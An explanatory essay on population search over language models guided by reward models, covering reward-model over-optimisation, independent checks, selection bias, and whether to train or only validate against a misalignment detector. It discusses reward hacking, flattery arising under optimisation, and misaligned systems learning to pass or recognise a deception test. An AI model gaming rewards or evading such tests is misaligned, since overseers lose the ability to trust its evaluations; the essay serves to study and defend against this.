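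In experiments on school maths problems, Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 responses per problem from a small language model, Phi-3-Mini. With a weak reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the language model's ordinary answers, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The researchers tuned β but left n at 8,192, and best-of-n might have done better with a smaller n.

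In both papers, selection happens once, from a fixed distribution. In a population search, a limit of 11 per generation would allow a factor of 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, after ten generations. The best settings for the first generation may also be wrong for later ones, when the candidates and the reward model's errors have changed.

Limiting distance from the starting model addresses this accumulation directly. The search can subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from fitness, or reject any candidate beyond a fixed divergence. It should measure distance from the original model, since limiting only each child's distance from its parent would let the lineage drift indefinitely. It should also compare the models' responses rather than their weights, because random drift can change weights greatly with little effect on responses. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty improved quality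 no more than stopping earlier did, so a distance limit controls optimisation pressure but does not correct the fitness value.

### New comparisons of the survivors

A developer can correct the fitness value by having people compare responses from the current survivors, then retraining the reward model with those comparisons added to its training data. The model then learns from the kinds of text the search has started to produce.

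Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this approach with PPO. In each of four rounds, a language model with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy and ran PPO again. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the newest comparisons or a sample of fixed size. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but some remained after the fourth. Most methods gained little after the third.

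Starting each round from the original fine-tuned model was reliable, although it limited how far training could go. When a round continued from earlier results instead, the model often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. A population search normally continues from its survivors, so the developer should keep copies of the original system and some early candidates to return to.

Some of the new pairs should compare a survivor's response with one from the starting system or an early generation. If every survivor has become flattering, comparing survivors only with each other will not reveal that people dislike the flattery.

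Once the reward model is retrained, stored fitness values are no longer comparable with new ones. The new model has different arbitrary constants, may have a different scale, and should have corrected some errors. Suppose the old model gave the leading candidate 1.4, partly for flattery, and the new one gives that candidate 0.6 and a child 0.9. A search that kept the stored 1.4 would discard the child, although the new model scores it higher.

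The search must therefore rescore the whole population, along with any archive and the record positions that Model Swarms uses. If it has saved the responses, it doesn't need to generate them again. For 20 candidates and 200 prompts, rescoring takes 4,000 calls to the reward model. A graph of fitness over time will jump at this point whether or not the candidates have improved.

### Independent checks and when to stop

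Different checks catch different errors.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward model, new prompts | luck and adaptation to the search prompts | every bias of the reward model |
| Second reward model | errors peculiar to the first | errors that both share |
| Blind human comparison | errors that both reward models share | faults that raters cannot see |

A second reward model is more useful if its base model and training comparisons differ from those of the first. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their trained models with a large reward model trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble, and again with PaLM 2, a Google language model that wasn't trained on them. They found more reward hacking when PaLM 2 was the judge. In a blind comparison, the raters don't know which system wrote each response, and the responses should appear in random order.

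The developer can run these checks on the leading candidate every few generations, stop when the independent results start to fall while fitness is still rising, and keep the system from the peak of those results. Because the results are noisy, one lower number isn't enough reason to stop. If raters make 400 comparisons at each check and the win rate is near 60%, its standard error is about 2.4 points. The difference between two checks has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a fall from 64% to 63% could easily be chance.

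Each use of a check to make a choice weakens it. If ten generations produced equally good leaders, the one with the highest monitoring score would on average appear 1.54 standard errors better than it was. There is also an upper limit on this bias. For a choice among G systems that the monitoring data did not help create, and noise that is roughly normal, it is at most

√(2 ln G) standard errors

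or 2.1 for ten systems. Aouad and colleagues trace the square root in their own formula to a 2016 analysis of this kind of selection bias by Russo and Zou.

The problem gets worse if the developer restarts the search with new settings whenever the monitoring score is too low. The monitoring score then becomes the fitness measure for a second, slower search. After 30 restarts of ten generations each, there are 300 systems to choose from, and the limit, which covers only luck, rises to 3.4 standard errors. The slower search will also favour systems that benefit from any systematic error in the second reward model or in the raters' taste, so the final decision needs data that nobody has used for monitoring.

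### Keeping a detector for finished systems

The same reasoning applies to tests for bad behaviour, such as deception. Matt MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* that a developer should use such a test to accept or reject finished systems, not train against it.

In his example, 10% of training runs produce an aligned system, meaning one that really has the aims its developer intended. Aligned systems pass the test 90% of the time and misaligned systems 10% of the time. If the developer trains new systems until one passes, the odds that it is aligned are the original odds multiplied by the ratio of the two pass rates:

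(10 : 90) × (90 : 10) = 1 : 1

A system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Only 18% of systems pass, so the developer should expect to train five or six to get one that passes.

Suppose training penalises a system for failing the test, and every misaligned system that fails has nearly the same weights as a misaligned one that passes. Training would then probably teach misaligned systems to pass and leave the share of aligned ones at 10%. MacDermott presents this result as an intuition because it depends on the path training takes, whereas the 50% follows mathematically from his assumptions.

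Those assumptions are strong. Each new system must be an independent draw from the same distribution, and earlier test results must not influence how the developer makes the next one. The pass rates must also be accurate for the systems under test. MacDermott concedes that developers normally use validation scores to decide what to try next and can overfit to them, though he considers this a much smaller problem than training on them. He also accepts that a weak test helps little when few systems are aligned to begin with. If 1% of systems are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing system has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

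One objection is that training ideas tend to succeed or fail together. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, adds that every rejection should therefore lower the developer's estimate of the share of aligned systems. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is feasible with current ideas, in which case 20% of runs succeed, and a 50% chance that no runs succeed. The average success rate is still 10%, but the probability that a system that passes is aligned now depends on how many failed before it.

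| Failures before the first pass | Chance that the passing system is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 19% |

If the developer continues until something passes, the overall chance is 35%, because a misaligned system will eventually pass even if no idea works.

The reply also shows that training on the test can be the better choice. If training raises the share of aligned systems from 10% to 60% but makes every system pass, the test becomes useless. Even so, 60% of the systems that pass are aligned, compared with 50% when the test is kept separate. If training raised the share only to 20%, keeping the test separate would be better. The formula doesn't determine which case is realistic.

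Using the test inside a population search breaks the assumption of independence, because candidates inherit traits from earlier ones that passed. With MacDermott's figures, removing every candidate that fails leaves a population that is half aligned. If the misaligned candidates passed by luck, a second round with new questions would raise the aligned share to 90%. But if they passed because of an inherited trait, such as recognising the test, their descendants will pass again and the share will stay at 50%. The share will fall if the misaligned candidates also have slightly higher proxy scores, because they will leave more descendants.

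A test used once on the winners of separately started searches is closer to the situation MacDermott describes. Even then, searches that share a reward model and a starting system are likely to share faults, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated searches would.

### A search of 20 candidates over 10 generations

In this hypothetical search, a developer uses separate data for measuring fitness, monitoring the search and making the final decision, and writes the stopping and deployment rules before the first generation.

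The developer sets aside 2,000 prompts for measuring fitness and uses 200 new ones in each generation. All 20 candidates, including survivors, answer the same 200, which makes 40,000 responses over ten generations. Three reward models built on different pretrained models score every response. The search subtracts each reward model's score for the starting system's response, puts the results on a common scale and uses their uncertainty-weighted average as the fitness. It drops any candidate whose text differs too much from the starting system's.

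After generation 5, people make 2,000 comparisons on prompts from the fitness set, many of them between survivors and the starting system. The developer retrains all three reward models on the old and new comparisons and rescores the population.

The developer monitors the search with 400 other prompts, which the leading candidate answers after every second generation. A fourth reward model, trained on different comparisons, scores the responses, and human raters compare them blind with the starting system's responses. The developer never uses these 2,000 human judgements for retraining.

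| Generation | Leader's fitness | Fourth reward model | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 56% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 61% |
| 6 | 0.8, retrained models | 0.9 | 64% |
| 8 | 1.2, retrained models | 0.9 | 63% |
| 10 | 1.5, retrained models | 0.7 | 57% |

Fitness falls between generations 4 and 6 because the reward models changed. From generation 6 to generation 10, fitness nearly doubles, but the human win rate drops by 7 points, about two standard errors, and the fourth reward model's score also drops. The developer therefore goes back to the leader from generation 6.

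The final decision uses 1,000 unused prompts, new raters and a test for deceptive behaviour that played no part in the search. The written rule requires a win rate of at least 55% and a pass on the test. The candidate wins 61% of the comparisons, with a standard error of 1.5 points. A somewhat lower figure than the earlier 64% is to be expected, because the developer chose generation 6 partly for that high result.

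If the candidate then fails the deception test, it is safer to find out why and then start a new search with a new set of final prompts. The developer should not just try the leaders from generations 4 and 8, which are closely related to the candidate and may have the same fault. Testing one after another until something passes would also turn the final check into another round of selection.
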